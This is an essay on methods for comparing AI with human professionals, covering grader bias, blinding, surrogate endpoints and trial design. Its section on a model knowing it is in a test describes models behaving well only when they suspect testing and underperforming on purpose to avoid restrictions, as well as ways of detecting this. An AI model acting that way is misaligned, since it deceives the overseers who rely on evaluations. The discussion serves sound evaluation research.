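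Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent a model grader from favouring its own answers. A model that has learned something false about a drug may repeat the error in its answer and then mark that answer as correct. It may also give higher marks to the length and phrasing that its training rewarded. Using a grader from a different company only partly solves the problem when the AI is compared with humans, because models from different companies may share tendencies that people lack. Researchers can have experts grade a sample of the tasks and check whether the model grader's errors favour the AI. They can then correct the score, or at least report the direction of the bias.

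Human graders can also favour what they know. The physicians in this study preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool, and 52% of them had accounts with it. Even when answers are unlabelled, regular users may recognise its style or be used to it. Physicians without accounts also preferred it, but by a smaller margin, so familiarity probably explains part of its lead. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

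### When participants know their arm

A doctor can't use an AI assistant without knowing it, so most studies of people with AI are open-label, meaning that participants aren't blinded. The officers in the Nairobi trial saw the tool's coloured signals, and MASAI's radiologists knew which mammograms had a risk score. Participants who expect AI to help may work harder when they have it. Those assigned to work without it may feel they are missing out and try less hard, or they may try harder to prove that they don't need it. These expectancy effects can make the AI look better or worse than it is.

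The effects of expectations are strongest when participants judge the result themselves. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers expected AI tools to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards thought the tools had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between what the programmers believed and the measured times is a reason not to rely on participants' own estimates.

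Participants who know they have the AI may behave differently, even when graders are blinded and outcomes are objective. If doctors with AI work longer because they find it interesting, the AI's measured benefit will include the results of the extra time. Researchers can record the time and compare it between arms. They can also give the control arm something that raises similar expectations, such as a new search tool. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right with their usual resources, 73% with the search tool and 78% with the AI. The AI's advantage is then 5 points over the search tool and 8 over the usual resources. A convincing but useless AI would be closer to a placebo, though it would give bad advice and participants would soon notice.

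Complete blinding is not always desirable, because people's beliefs about AI are sometimes part of its effect in practice. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people, but labelling the messages as AI-written reduced this effect. A blinded comparison would show which messages are better written, but a health service that has to tell patients when they are talking to an AI needs the result with the label.

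### When the AI knows that it is in a test

EchoNet's AI was able to trace a heart but not to recognise a trial. Modern language models are trained on text about AI testing, including descriptions of well-known tests, and may detect that a task looks artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A similar problem occurs with people, who may wash their hands more often when an observer is in the ward. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that the problem is growing. In late 2026, cards from both Anthropic and OpenAI described new models that showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier ones.

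Whether a model knows it is being tested matters more for some endpoints than for others. If it has to diagnose a patient or fix a program, knowing about the test isn't enough to score well, although the model may check its work more carefully. It could also do worse on purpose, for instance if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable, because a model can follow the rules when it suspects a test and ignore them otherwise. Human participants usually know they are in a study because they consented to it, so researchers comparing conduct should examine how both humans and models behave when they think nobody is checking.

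Researchers usually judge whether a model is aware of being tested by checking whether its written reasoning mentions the possibility. This check can miss cases, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. It can also overstate awareness, because a model that mentions a possible test in nearly every evaluation may do so just as often in real use. In that case, the mentions don't show that the model can distinguish evaluations from real use.

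Researchers can use the blinding index to check whether a model can tell when it is being tested. They give the model, or a copy of it, a mixture of tests and real tasks and ask which is which. A model that answers "test" every time has an index of 1 on the tests and −1 on the real tasks, which average to zero. Its good behavior in tests may then carry over to real use, for as long as it continues to classify real tasks as tests. A model with a high average can distinguish the two, so its behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The index only measures the model's answers, so a low average does not prove that the model cannot distinguish tests from real tasks.

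Researchers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from real work, with its unclear instructions, irrelevant files and interruptions. They can also measure the effect of awareness directly, by telling the model in a random half of the tasks that it is being tested. If it behaves the same way in both halves, that is some reassurance, unless it had already recognised all the tasks as tests. Developers have therefore also altered models' internal computations to suppress signs of awareness, then checked whether the models behaved worse. The alteration may have other effects, so a change in behaviour is hard to attribute to awareness alone.

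## Choosing what to measure

The outcome that matters, such as whether patients live longer, is often rare, slow to appear or expensive to measure. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, an easier measure that they expect to change with that outcome. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and a medical exam score is a surrogate for good care.

### The CAST trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had several drugs that suppressed these beats. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an archived summary of the research, it was unclear whether suppressing them prolonged life. A pilot study of 500 patients tested which drugs suppressed the beats, and the main trial then counted deaths.

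Before randomisation, patients tried the drugs in search of one that worked. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 found one, and only these went on to receive either the drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. They also stopped a second trial early, which tested a third drug, moricizine. A later article, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and that a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

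### When a surrogate is valid

Let a be a treatment's effect on the surrogate, b the change in the outcome that each unit of change in the surrogate causes, and c the treatment's effect on the outcome by any other route. If these effects simply add up,

total effect = a × b + c

A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome isn't enough to determine the surrogate's effect on the outcome (b), because something else may cause both. For example, a scarred heart may produce extra beats and also be more likely to stop, but a drug that suppresses the beats doesn't remove the scar. The correlation also gives no information about the treatment's effect on the outcome by other routes (c). In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra beats but more patients died, so unless the beats were protective, the drugs must have done harm by another route.

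In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed what became the standard conditions for a valid surrogate. It must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once researchers know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A single trial can rarely prove that a surrogate can stand in for the outcome. ICH's E9 guideline lists three more practical kinds of evidence: a plausible biological link, studies in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which treatments' effects on the surrogate matched their effects on the outcome. The CAST drugs had only the first two. According to E9, a surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for a drug that acts differently.

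That warning applies to AI, which reaches its answers very differently from people. Doctors who pass an exam have usually also spent years with patients, so they tend to have skills that the exam doesn't test. An AI can get the same score without those skills. When researchers compare AI with people, the "treatment" is whoever does the work, and Prentice's condition requires that equal scores mean equally good work. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji doubts that multiple-choice exams show how well even real doctors perform. The article cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

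### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, the AI receives the project's code and the report, and writes a patch (a change to the code). A program then runs two sets of tests, one for whether the problem is gone and one for whether everything else still works. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the project.

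For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told who wrote it. As a human baseline, they also reviewed 47 patches that people wrote and the projects had already merged.

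The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and wrote an acceptable patch for about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Because passing the tests was weaker evidence of acceptable work for AI patches than for human ones, the tests failed Prentice's condition for a surrogate.

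METR warns against treating this as a fair contest between AI and people. The models had one attempt, whereas programmers normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, which may explain part of the gap. The baseline is also imprecise. It is 68% of only 47 patches, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. At the ends of that range, the average gap would be 16 or 30 points instead of 24, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

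Maintainers rejected some patches only for style, but rejected others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The choice of endpoint also changed the models' time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when a program judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did, though these are rough estimates because the tasks varied little in length. Newer models are much more capable, so the gap may be different now.

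### From code to finished software

A maintainer's approval is still a surrogate, because merged code may never reach a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

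| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully report that AI raised its programmers' output by 30% if it counted releases, 180% if it counted commits, or more than 1,600% if it counted lines of code.

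Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and more code doesn't make them faster. In the model they fitted, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Suppose that one stage of production combines code X and human effort H, both starting at 1 and counting equally. With this elasticity, its output is

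Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code it can't exceed 1.26.

The effect on users seems even smaller. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt a tool just when they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no such jump when they applied their method to coding tools without AI, which makes this explanation less likely. Releases are also an imperfect endpoint, because one may contain more improvements than another. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the bottlenecks may be different.

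### Process and outcome in medicine

In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian divided the quality of medical care into three parts. Structure is what a clinic has, such as staff and equipment. Process is what its staff do, such as choosing tests and making diagnoses, and outcome is what happens to the patient. Ranji used this scheme in his reply to the JAMA essay in August 2026. Hospitals have spent decades measuring and improving processes, and he says they learnt that a better process score doesn't necessarily mean better care. Some process measures are closely linked to patients' health, while others came into wide use on weak evidence. Ranji objects that many of the studies cited as evidence of AI's superiority measure separate processes, such as gathering information or following guidelines.

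In diagnosis, a good process score can conceal worse care. If a study scores only the final diagnosis, ordering another test can raise the score but carries no penalty, even though tests cost money and produce false alarms. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients for malaria and 26 of them have it. If the test is wrong for 3% of healthy people, it will flag about 29 healthy patients, more than the number who are ill. For this reason, the study of MAI-DxO measured the cost of tests as well as accuracy.

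*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured the same AI advice in several ways. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with a three-year diploma examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested many patients for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia, and had academic physicians review the notes of 59 patients.

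| Source of the verdict | Effect of the AI's feedback |
|---|---|
| Health workers | It helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians, from the notes | The share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | No significant change in the share of plans with an error |
| Laboratory tests | No significant increase in the cases found |

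The choice of patients doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of physicians. On the same 59 patients, the clinic physicians saw a fall of only 4 points, which was not significant. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have understood long-term risks better, especially from high blood pressure, or that the clinic physicians knew from meeting the patients which treatments would work.

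The clinic physicians also judged that the AI's feedback raised the number of unhelpful tests from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, while diagnoses did not improve. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia. Nobody treated a patient according to these plans, so even this study did not measure outcomes.

### The London discharge summaries

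When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that tells the patient's GP (family doctor) what happened and what to do next. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays. For about half, GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary from the patient's record, and for the rest the researchers used the clinician's original. Twelve doctors, who did not know which summaries were the AI's, judged whether they could sign off each one with only minor changes. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries and 70% of the clinicians'.

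The study came out in JAMA Network Open in November 2026. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers planned a non-inferiority test, which the AI easily passed. The doctors also rated the potential harm from missing or incorrect information, and 26.2% of the AI's summaries scored 3 or higher, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'.

Sign-off is a process endpoint based on a doctor's opinion, and so is a rating of potential harm, because nobody followed the patients to see whether harm occurred. The link between good summaries and patients' health comes from other research. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) says that good summaries are "associated with" better outcomes, but hospitals that write good summaries may also provide better care in other ways. Imperial College London plans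 to study next whether GPs find the AI's summaries useful.

An approval rate also depends on which errors the doctors notice. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (October 2026), Yesil reports that some AI errors get past human checks and reach patients. If an AI's mistakes are harder to spot than a clinician's, approval rates will favour the AI.

The 70% is close to the 68% of human patches that METR's maintainers accepted. In both studies, experts rejected almost a third of the work that had already been through the normal process. Without a human baseline, an AI with a 70% approval rate would have seemed to fall well short of professional standards.

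### The source of the right answers

The reference standard, the source of the answers counted as correct, can favour one side even when the endpoint is well chosen. If experts write the answer key, an AI's score measures how often it agrees with them. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 cases. An AI that gets every case right scores 90. Suppose also that human participants get 12 cases wrong, but on eight of these they give the same wrong answer as the key. They lose marks only for their other four mistakes and for the two cases where they are right and the key is wrong, so they score 94 and rank above the AI that made no mistakes. Participants are likely to share the experts' mistakes if they trained in the same way.

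The Nigerian study shows that this can happen in practice. Blood tests found anaemia in 10.9% of the adults tested for it, but the clinic physicians had failed to order a test for almost all of them. If the AI had recommended a test for one of these patients, it would have been right but would have scored worse on agreement with the physicians, one of the study's measures.

Automatic software tests can have a similar bias, because programmers often wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can reject other valid solutions. Such rejections seem uncommon in SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them.

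Measuring a later event can avoid these biases. The interval cancers in the MASAI trial were tumours that doctors found between screenings, regardless of how the radiologists or the AI had assessed the original images. This measure favours neither side as long as researchers follow both groups equally closely. If patients in one arm had more check-ups between screenings, doctors would find more of their cancers and that arm's screening would look worse. Cancers found at the screening itself are a less neutral measure, because some would never have caused illness, and a method that finds more of these looks better without helping anyone.

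### Preferences and combined scores

GDPval and many similar studies use the grader's preference as the endpoint. This suits work that has no answer key, but a preference shows only which piece is better, not by how much. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports. Ninety are each worth $10 more than an expert's, but each of the other ten contains a mistake that costs the client $500. A careful grader would prefer the AI's report 90% of the time, although using the AI would cost the client $4,100 overall. Researchers can detect such losses by also asking graders to estimate the cost of each mistake.

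Composite scores add several measures together and can hide a loss in one of them. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital graded 292 pairs of summaries without knowing their source, giving up to five points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 for both the AI and the physicians, but the AI's summaries were significantly less complete and made up for it by being more concise. The total gave both qualities equal weight, although a missing diagnosis is usually worse for a patient than a wordy paragraph. Both of a summary's reviewers trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it but only 85.3% when the AI had, which suggests that they also considered completeness more important.

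Medical trials often combine different kinds of events into one endpoint because this gives them more events to count. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients treated by people, 10 die and 90 others return to the clinic, while among 1,000 treated by an AI, 15 die and 65 others return. The combined endpoint is lower for the AI, at 80 events compared with 100, although 50% more of its patients died. Treatment failure in the Nairobi trial was also a combined endpoint.

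Researchers should report each part of a composite endpoint separately. They can also require the AI to be non-inferior on every part that matters. This doesn't raise the risk of a false claim, because the AI has to pass all the tests, but it makes passing harder. If two endpoints are unrelated and the study has 90% power on each, an AI that is good enough on both will pass both only 81% of the time.

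### Choosing among many endpoints

A claim based on whichever endpoint came out well needs a stricter test. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Agweyu and colleagues reported about 13 secondary comparisons from the Nairobi trial without adjusting for their number. The corrected threshold would be about 0.004. The improvements in notes, diagnoses and treatment plans meet it, with p-values below 0.001. Officers with the AI also classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%), but this result does not meet the corrected threshold (p = 0.023). With that many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result.

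This correction works only if researchers disclose every endpoint they measured. In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues specified their primary outcomes in advance, including whether the clinic physicians found any error in a plan. Those physicians' ratings did not improve significantly at the 5% level on any of these outcomes. A team could instead have truthfully announced that health workers found the AI helpful in 95% of visits, or that academic physicians found far fewer errors.

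### When a surrogate is good enough

The main argument for surrogates is that the outcomes people care about most are often too rare to measure. In the Nairobi trial, only 31 of 9,347 patients died or were hospitalized. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events, and they decided not to extend their own. Surrogates can also give results sooner, since a program can run thousands of software tests in a day, whereas a model may be obsolete before a two-year trial ends. Ratings of notes or diagnoses can also reveal a problem before enough patients have been harmed for it to show in the outcomes.

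A surrogate is often more reliable for rejecting an AI than for approving one. Maintainers would rarely have accepted a patch that failed the tests, but they turned down many that passed. Developers can therefore use automatic tests to discard weak systems and save the experts' time for the rest. The CAST investigators used their surrogate similarly when they chose drugs in the pilot study, but they still counted deaths before concluding anything about survival.

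Researchers can also check a surrogate on a sample and repeat the check for each new model. Repeating it matters especially for AI because developers often train models to pass automatic tests, which can raise the scores more than it improves the work. Suppose one model passes the tests on 50% of problems, and maintainers accept 60% of a random sample of the passing patches. Its successor passes on 70%, but maintainers accept only 40% of the sample. The test score rose by 20 points, but the share of problems with an acceptable patch fell from 30% to 28%.

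## Selecting cases, fixing versions and reporting results

Even a good endpoint can mislead if researchers measure it on the wrong cases. Eligibility rules determine which patients may take part in a drug trial. A trial that admits only people under 65 with one disease may produce a clear result, but doctors can't be sure it holds for an 80-year-old with three diseases. Comparisons of AI with people have eligibility rules too, although researchers often describe them as data cleaning.

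### How eligibility rules shaped MIRA's result

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient (a language model that answers from a real patient's notes), orders tests, reads the results and gives a final diagnosis. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. On 311 cases, MIRA got 87.8% of diagnoses right. Four German specialists working on the same cases with the same tools got 78.1% right.

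Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a urinary tract infection. Neither side had to choose a diagnosis from this list, but the mix of conditions still affected the score. On the full set of 574 cases, MIRA recognised 98.6% of appendicitis cases, which made up a quarter of the set, but only 72.4% of pneumonias and 77.6% of urinary infections. If the set had contained only pneumonias and urinary infections, in the proportions that American emergency departments saw in 2022, MIRA would have scored about 75%.

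The most important rule was that Ferber and colleagues kept a case only if the emergency department's diagnosis matched the one at discharge. This removed patients whose doctors had first suspected something else, for whom a second opinion could be most valuable. Because the original doctors were right about every patient who remained, the specialists' 78.1% can't show how often emergency doctors recognise these diseases, and the study can't show whether MIRA would catch what they miss.

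Referees raised this problem in their reports, which the journal published with *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). One objected that the team had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses. The team answered that it had excluded cases only when essential information was missing. That is true of the last step, in which two physicians reviewed 600 cases and removed 26. This step hardly matters, because even if MIRA had got all 26 wrong, it would have scored 85.0% on all 600 cases instead of 88.9% on those that remained. But the team's answer does not cover the earlier rule about matching diagnoses. Another referee asked the team to test the system on some of the excluded cases, which would have shown how much the rules mattered, but the team declined.

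All the patients had also been admitted to hospital, so the main test could not show whether MIRA would send the right people home. In response to the referees, the team wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who did not.

The choice of physicians also affected the result. The first version of the paper compared MIRA with four trainees, a radiologist and a cancer specialist, who together got 71.1% right. After the referees objected, the team recruited the four specialists, who had 7 to 11 years of experience, and MIRA's lead shrank from 16.7 percentage points to 9.7. None of the ten physicians was a specialist in emergency medicine, because Germany has no such specialty. They resemble the staff of a German emergency department, but a claim about American departments would require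 a comparison with American emergency physicians.

MIRA diagnosed more accurately from the records than four German specialists who were using an unfamiliar interface. The patients had all been admitted to hospital, and each had one of eight diseases that emergency doctors had recognised at once. The study therefore doesn't support the broader claim that AI outperforms physicians.

Eligibility rules can also put an AI at a disadvantage. Google's researchers built RxQA, a test about medicines, partly from questions that their Gemini model could answer only after reading the drug's label. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this probably made the questions harder than those in ordinary practice. This selection would have lowered the scores of Gemini-based systems in particular when they had to answer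 from memory.

Newer studies include more diseases. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested another agent on 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases, and *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) offers 10,000 cases of 19 conditions. But both use data from the same Boston hospital, and a clinician limited the larger set to conditions that the available tools could diagnose. A simpler way to represent ordinary work is to include every patient who arrives in a given month and count those without a clear diagnosis as a separate group.

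### Questions that a model has already seen

A drug can't remember the patients in its trial, but a language model may have read the test questions, with their answers, during training. No drug trial has a close equivalent of this fault. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would get a share p of new ones right, its expected score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that has memorised 20% of a test and would get 70% of new questions right scores 76% on the test. It would tie with experts who score 76%, although it would trail them by 6 points on new questions.

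Researchers seldom know c, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Ferber and colleagues think it unlikely that MIRA's underlying model was trained on MIMIC-IV, since researchers must register to get it, but they accept that their result may be an upper bound.

Researchers can look for memorisation by altering the questions. Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. Such a drop would be expected if the models had partly relied on recognising a familiar answer.

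The drop in scores has another possible explanation besides memorisation. Handler writes that the questions still required the same reasoning, which isn't quite right. Someone who knows the correct answer can pick it without considering the others, but choosing "none of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative. People may find that harder too. To find out whether the weakness is peculiar to AI, researchers would have to give physicians both versions and compare their drop in scores with the AI's.

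Cases from after the model's training give more direct evidence. In the MAI-DxO study, AI systems tended to do better on the 56 most recent cases than on the older ones, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But the next model's training data may include these cases. Test owners can delay this by keeping the questions and answers private.

### What to fix in advance

In a drug trial, researchers fix the pill and the dose before the first patient enrols. An AI system has many more settings, and changing one takes seconds, so the protocol should fix at least the following:

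| Item | What the protocol should state | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The dated release of the model, and its tools | The provider updates the model halfway through |
| Prompts | The full instructions, and the cases used to develop them | The team tunes the prompt on the test cases |
| Attempts | How many the AI gets, and how the team will choose among them | The best of several runs passes for a single attempt |
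| Exclusions | Which cases to leave out, and how to score refusals, timeouts and other intercurrent events | Cases disappear after the AI has failed them |
| Analysis | The marking rules, the main comparison and the margin | The team picks the analysis that favours its system |

Marking rules can affect results as much as the model does. In the first version of the MIRA paper, the agent matched 94.6% of the medicines that patients took at home, and the physicians matched 5.1%. Most of this gap came from the marking. Many physicians had written something like "continue home medications", as doctors often do in an emergency department, and the marking rule gave no credit for it. Once the team gave credit for such notes, the new group of specialists departed from the hospital's record on only 11.5% of decisions.

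Trying several configurations and reporting the best one also inflates a score. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 100 questions, each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, and their results vary independently. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the best of the ten will average about 86%. If experts score 85%, there is about a 75% chance that at least one prompt will reach that score, which would let the team claim parity for a system that is really 5 points worse. With 1,000 questions, the best score would average about 82%. The inflation is also smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same questions, as similar prompts usually do.

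Researchers can still test several prompts if, as with the best of several experts, they choose the winner on one set of cases and measure its accuracy on another. Google's team used 20 practice scenarios to choose the design of AMIE's treatment-planning component, then compared AMIE with physicians on 100 separate scenarios.

A team that doesn't want to reveal its prompts before the test can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file containing them. When the team later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the prompts haven't changed.

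### AMIE with a newer model

The version of AMIE that did at least as well as physicians at managing patients over several visits had two parts. One talked to the patient and worked through several steps before each reply, while the other consulted clinical guidelines and planned the treatment. Both used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google had trained further on medical conversations.

Liévin and colleagues also tested how much of this performance came from the design and how much from the underlying model. A simulated patient went through the 100 scenarios with 12 combinations of model and design, and a language model rated the results. The table shows the share of visits rated favourably for five of the combinations, and the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) gives it for all 12.

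| Criterion | Older model, simple prompt | Older model, AMIE's design | AMIE as compared with physicians | Newer model, simple prompt | Newer model, AMIE's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Plans appropriate management | 77.7% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

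The older model is Gemini 1.5 Flash and the newer one is Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without the extra medical training. The design added 20 points to the older model's score for family history but less than 2 to the newer model's. The newer model with a simple prompt did better than AMIE on all three criteria. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* concludes that AI development appears to have overtaken AMIE.

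One weakness of this evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash both played the patient and rated the results, so its ratings may be biased towards its own work. They also differ from the specialists' ratings. In the comparison with physicians, specialists judged at least 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate at every visit, while the figure in the table is 72.3%. A score that is already 95% also leaves little room for the test to show an improvement. On monitoring, the design reduced the newer model's unfavourable ratings from 8.7% to 3.7%, a larger proportional reduction than for the older model.

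RxQA has an answer key, so it avoids the problem of a model judging itself. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 scored about as well on it as AMIE, but they received the relevant drug labels, while AMIE had to look them up.

### When the trial outlasts the system

These results support a serious objection to holding AI to the standards of clinical trials, which is that a system may be obsolete before its trial finishes. A hospital that waits for the trial may get reliable results for a product it can no longer buy. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, the main model in MIRA, both came out in May 2024, but the papers on AMIE and MIRA did not appear until June 2026. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight comparisons with physicians published between 2024 and 2026, and in every one the developer had released a newer model before publication. At METR's estimated doubling time of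 131 days, the time horizon of the best models on software tasks would grow almost fiftyfold in two years.

A favourable result for an old system may not hold for its successors, even if they are better overall, because an update can improve one skill and damage another. With a simple prompt, the extra medical training raised the older Gemini model's score for family history from 64.3% to 82.0%, but lowered its score for appropriate management from 77.7% to 69.7%. Updates therefore need some new evidence, and the practical problem is how to get it quickly.

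Much of the delay comes from the human arm, which researchers can often reuse. If they keep the cases and the physicians' answers, they can test a new model on the same cases the week it comes out. This works as long as the constancy assumption holds and the cases stay out of the model's training data.

A further step is a silent trial, in which the AI runs on current patients' data in a clinic but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Researchers later compare that output with what happened. A silent trial can reveal missing records, unusual patients and technical failures within weeks, without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes. It can't show whether staff would follow the AI's advice or whether patients would benefit.

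A conventional randomised trial compares the same treatments until it ends, whereas a platform trial keeps running as treatments enter and leave under one protocol. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design to test several treatments for COVID-19. An AI platform could keep a permanent arm of doctors working without AI and add each new version as it appears. Testing three versions at the same time with 1,000 patients per arm would take 4,000 patients, including the shared control arm, while three separate trials would need 6,000. Researchers should compare each version only with control patients enrolled during the same period, since care changes over time. They also need to correct for the number of versions, as they would for several endpoints.

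Adaptive designs allow other changes during a trial, such as dropping a weak version early, if the protocol sets the rules beforehand. A trial can also let the AI update as it would in practice, in which case the estimand is the effect of using whatever version is current rather than one particular version. This may be what a hospital wants to know, but one harmful update could go unnoticed if the average result is good.

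In the August 2026 review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues argue that conventional trials are too static and slow for AI. They recommend continuously monitoring the AI's technical performance and its apparent benefit to patients, and setting rules for when a warning sign should trigger a new trial. Their proposal concerns AI that makes predictions, such as which patients will deteriorate. A hospital that used a general-purpose model for many jobs would have to monitor each job separately.

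The amount of new evidence should depend on the update. A change to the colour of a button needs almost none. For a revised prompt, it may be enough to rerun stored cases. If one version is right and the other wrong on 6% of cases, the formula for paired tests requires about 1,575 cases to show, with 90% power, that an equally good new version is less than 2 percentage points worse. Running that many is feasible when no people have to repeat the work. A new underlying model should also go through a silent trial, and a new use, such as advising patients directly, may need a randomised trial. Manufacturers can set out such rules in the predetermined change control plans that regulators already accept.

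Staged testing also saves time, because only systems that pass the quicker studies go on to the slowest ones. AMIE, for example, was tested with actors before real patients. In a feasibility study summarised in the supplement, it took patients' histories before urgent care appointments while safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to intervene. Blinded assessors found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's plans and the physicians'. This result is a reasonable basis for a larger trial, though it does not prove that AMIE's plans are as good as the physicians'.

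These methods answer much of the objection, but rare harms and long-term benefits still take years to measure, and some systems will be obsolete by then. For those outcomes, hospitals have to rely on evidence from earlier versions and watch for signs that the new version differs.

### What the reporting checklists require

Readers can judge whether old evidence applies to a new version of an AI only if researchers report exactly what they tested. SPIRIT-AI, for protocols, and CONSORT-AI, for reports of finished trials, add AI items to the general checklists for trials. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sets of items. Researchers should describe the AI, its intended use and setting, how they handled its inputs and outputs, how people interacted with it and what expertise those people needed. CONSORT-AI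 also covers the version of the algorithm, poor-quality input data, errors and access to the algorithm.

The general checklist, CONSORT 2025, requires researchers to describe the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for others to replicate them, to say who was in each analysis, and to report important changes to the plan, including any outcomes or analyses added later. They must also say where readers can find the protocol, the analysis plan and the data. Reporting all this would expose many of the faults described in this section, but CONSORT 2025 has no items specific to AI, so researchers need to use it with CONSORT-AI.

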